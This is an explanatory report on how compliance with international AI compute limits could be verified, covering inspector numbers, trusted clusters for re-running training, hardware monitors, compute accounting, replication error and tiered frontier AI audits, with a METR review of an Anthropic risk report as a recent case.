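Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the world for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections per inspector a year. Colossus 2 alone now has about 5% of that assumed computing capacity, so the worldwide total may soon exceed the assumption, if it hasn't already. The number of inspectors needed is proportional to total capacity and inversely proportional to the size of run they are looking for, so the same assumptions give about 23 inspectors for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

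### The cost of re-running, and who sees the data

The running costs Shavit identifies are pausing the chips, storing the transcripts and repeating parts of the training. The scheme has no cost estimate, but Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase.

Repeating even a small share of a large run takes substantial time. One per cent of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in about 11 days at 40% utilisation. The same cluster would need about 290 days to repeat one per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Unless inspectors used a larger cluster or repeated a smaller share, the check would take longer than many training runs.

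Developers would be reluctant to give inspectors their data and model weights. Shavit therefore proposes repeating the training on a "trusted cluster" that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the transcript, both sides run the test, and the inspectors learn only the result.

The registry of chips needs international cooperation too. Countries that make advanced chips would have to record every one, and the registry would have to list each chip's owner and any resale. This was plausible in 2023 because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make the necessary kind of chip.

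Equipment already in use is a bigger obstacle. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of replacing 4 million H100s, if they turned out to be too insecure to retrofit, at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

Two technical problems would remain even with secure chips. Chips cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would exempt some chips from the scheme at first. A clean result would then cover only the chips that the developer had let inspectors monitor. There is also no proven way to show that a transcript is genuine. Researchers have defeated earlier tests, and Shavit leaves a secure one to future work.

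Physical inspections can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China, which included deceiving on-site inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read serial numbers and also test whether the equipment works.

### Evidence that accumulates continuously

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose having hardware do much of an inspector's work. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can observe all data entering and leaving the chip. These second processors could combine their records to confirm that a model's training had stayed below a compute limit, without revealing the exact amount used.

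A monitoring system with a record covering every day would deal with secrecy better than sending in inspectors. It would nearly eliminate the delay in verification, and no audit schedule would be needed. To win the trust of rival states, the design would have to be fully open to examination and resist tampering by governments. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

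In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed devices that count a chip's operations as technically plausible but without a working prototype. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. If work had started that month, widespread use would come between late 2031 and 2034. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and they would be weak evidence if a developer wanted to mislead an overseer.

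Another option is to record the data passing between servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps, devices that would save random samples of this traffic for comparison with the work the developer had declared. Operators could fit some versions to existing clusters. A tap that saved everything at 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps would have to discard nearly all the traffic. Confirming from the remaining samples that a cluster ran only the declared program is still an unsolved problem.

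### Accounting for every chip-hour

Even a genuine transcript of one run does not show that the developer did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into four questions:

- Did the declared work really happen as described?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared clusters do any large undeclared work?
- Are there any undeclared clusters?

An overseer needs a good answer to all four, because a developer that wants to hide a violation will choose the weakest check. Compute accounting deals with undeclared work on declared clusters. In its simplest form, the verifier counts the hours that the chips were active and works out how many of them the confirmed work explains:

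hours explained = confirmed operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

The verifier has to assume that the developer worked efficiently. If it accepted a low utilisation figure, the developer could attribute more hours to the declared work than that work needed, and use the extra hours for undeclared work.

Assuming a high utilisation rate can make an honest developer look suspicious. Suppose Company A used all of its 23.0 million chip-hours for declared work at 35% utilisation, performing 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A verifier that assumes 50% will find that this work explains only 70% of the hours. The other 6.9 million could have produced 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a second model above the EU threshold. If the verifier assumes 40%, only 2.9 million hours remain unexplained, and they could have produced no more than 0.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

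The paper suggests that the verifier could help inefficient developers improve, or base its assumption on what similar clusters achieve. It also describes two ways to use physical sensors. The first estimates the number of operations from each chip's power use. This is difficult because operations per unit of energy depend on the type of work and on the chip's speed and temperature. Meta noticed that its training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1–2% with the time of day. The second compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

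Finer measurements give smaller errors but cost more. A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre's energy use, but the reading includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip could require making and installing millions of sensors, and possibly redesigning servers. According to the paper, these methods are likely to leave substantial errors even when they work well, so they suit rules that can tolerate a small share of unexplained computing.

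### Problems with repeating a computation

Compute accounting works only if the verifier can confirm the declared work, which requires re-running parts of it. The verifier can repeat segments of training and re-run the model on a random sample of users' questions. Scientific simulations can be checked in a similar way.

Repeating a training computation may give a slightly different result even if the developer reported it honestly. Computers round floating-point numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and chips working in parallel do not always add in the same order. Using a different type of chip can also change the result. The verifier must either control these differences, which may be expensive, or measure how large they normally are and treat only larger ones as suspicious.

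The research so far is moderately encouraging. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that developers could probably control hardware randomness with little overhead when a model is answering questions. In some training experiments, the random differences were small compared with the signs of a false declaration. But these tests were limited and far smaller in scale than most AI developers' work.

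A matching result must also be hard to obtain without doing the declared work. The paper therefore adds tests, such as checking that training began from random weights, that the data came in a random order, and that each saved version of the model fits the most recent data best. The test of data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own data during training. This is a serious limitation because developers have quickly expanded that kind of training.

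### What human auditors can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts with access to confidential information should examine AI companies' safety and security. Their audits would cover much more than compute, including the risk of misuse, protection against theft and how the company makes decisions. They define four levels of assurance, which differ greatly in what an auditor could say about training runs:

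| Level | Length | Evidence about training | Could it detect an undisclosed run? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | The company's own statements | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Several months or more | Samples of training logs and records of how the company allocated its compute | No | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Detailed logs and full compute accounting | Major runs, if the accounting is good enough | Several million dollars a year |
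| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Even relatively small runs | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. With quick and significant investment, they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

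Using human auditors does not avoid the technical problems of compute accounting. At the third level, an auditor should be able to report that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", but nobody can do so reliably until the accounting works. At the second level, an auditor can compare a declared run with samples of its logs and may well find careless errors, but still has to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not trying to deceive anyone.

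The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that money is not the main obstacle for large developers. A $1 million audit would add about 2% to Company A's $46 million rental bill, and a much smaller percentage to the cost of a larger run. Finding enough qualified auditors could be harder. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but they also call for outside checks on audit quality and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

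The proposed audits are also meant to avoid the conflict of interest that undermined the audits in Gujarat. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving to or from an AI company. At the third level and above, someone other than the company would have to pay them.

To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The public would get a summary or an edited report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full version. Jurisdiction matters most at the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues think an agreement between the United States and China might require. Governments would probably have to take part in those audits, and auditors might need security clearances from several countries.

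Personnel interviews and whistleblower programmes would need less preparation than most of the technical methods. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Keeping that many people quiet about a forbidden run would be difficult. But the paper warns that a company might involve only a small, trusted group, and that automation could reduce the number who need to know.

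### Periodic and continuous review

Brundage and colleagues argue that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. They propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture periodically, review major events such as a new release or serious incident when they happen, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when one of them no longer held.

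This approach could work well for compute reports. The start of a large run could trigger a review, and the finding could expire if the developer extended the run beyond its declared length. The auditor would still need to give early results or monitor the run directly to finish before the run ended.

METR's review of Anthropic is a recent example of a late check. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. METR had access to internal data for a related assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research.

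The checking delay was about three months, shorter than most delays in energy and pollution reporting but as long as many training runs. At twice the earlier pace, those three months would have produced about as much progress as six months did before. METR was also checking an account of research progress, which is harder to measure than training compute.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could correct the company's account, but the public cannot examine most of the strongest evidence for the correction.
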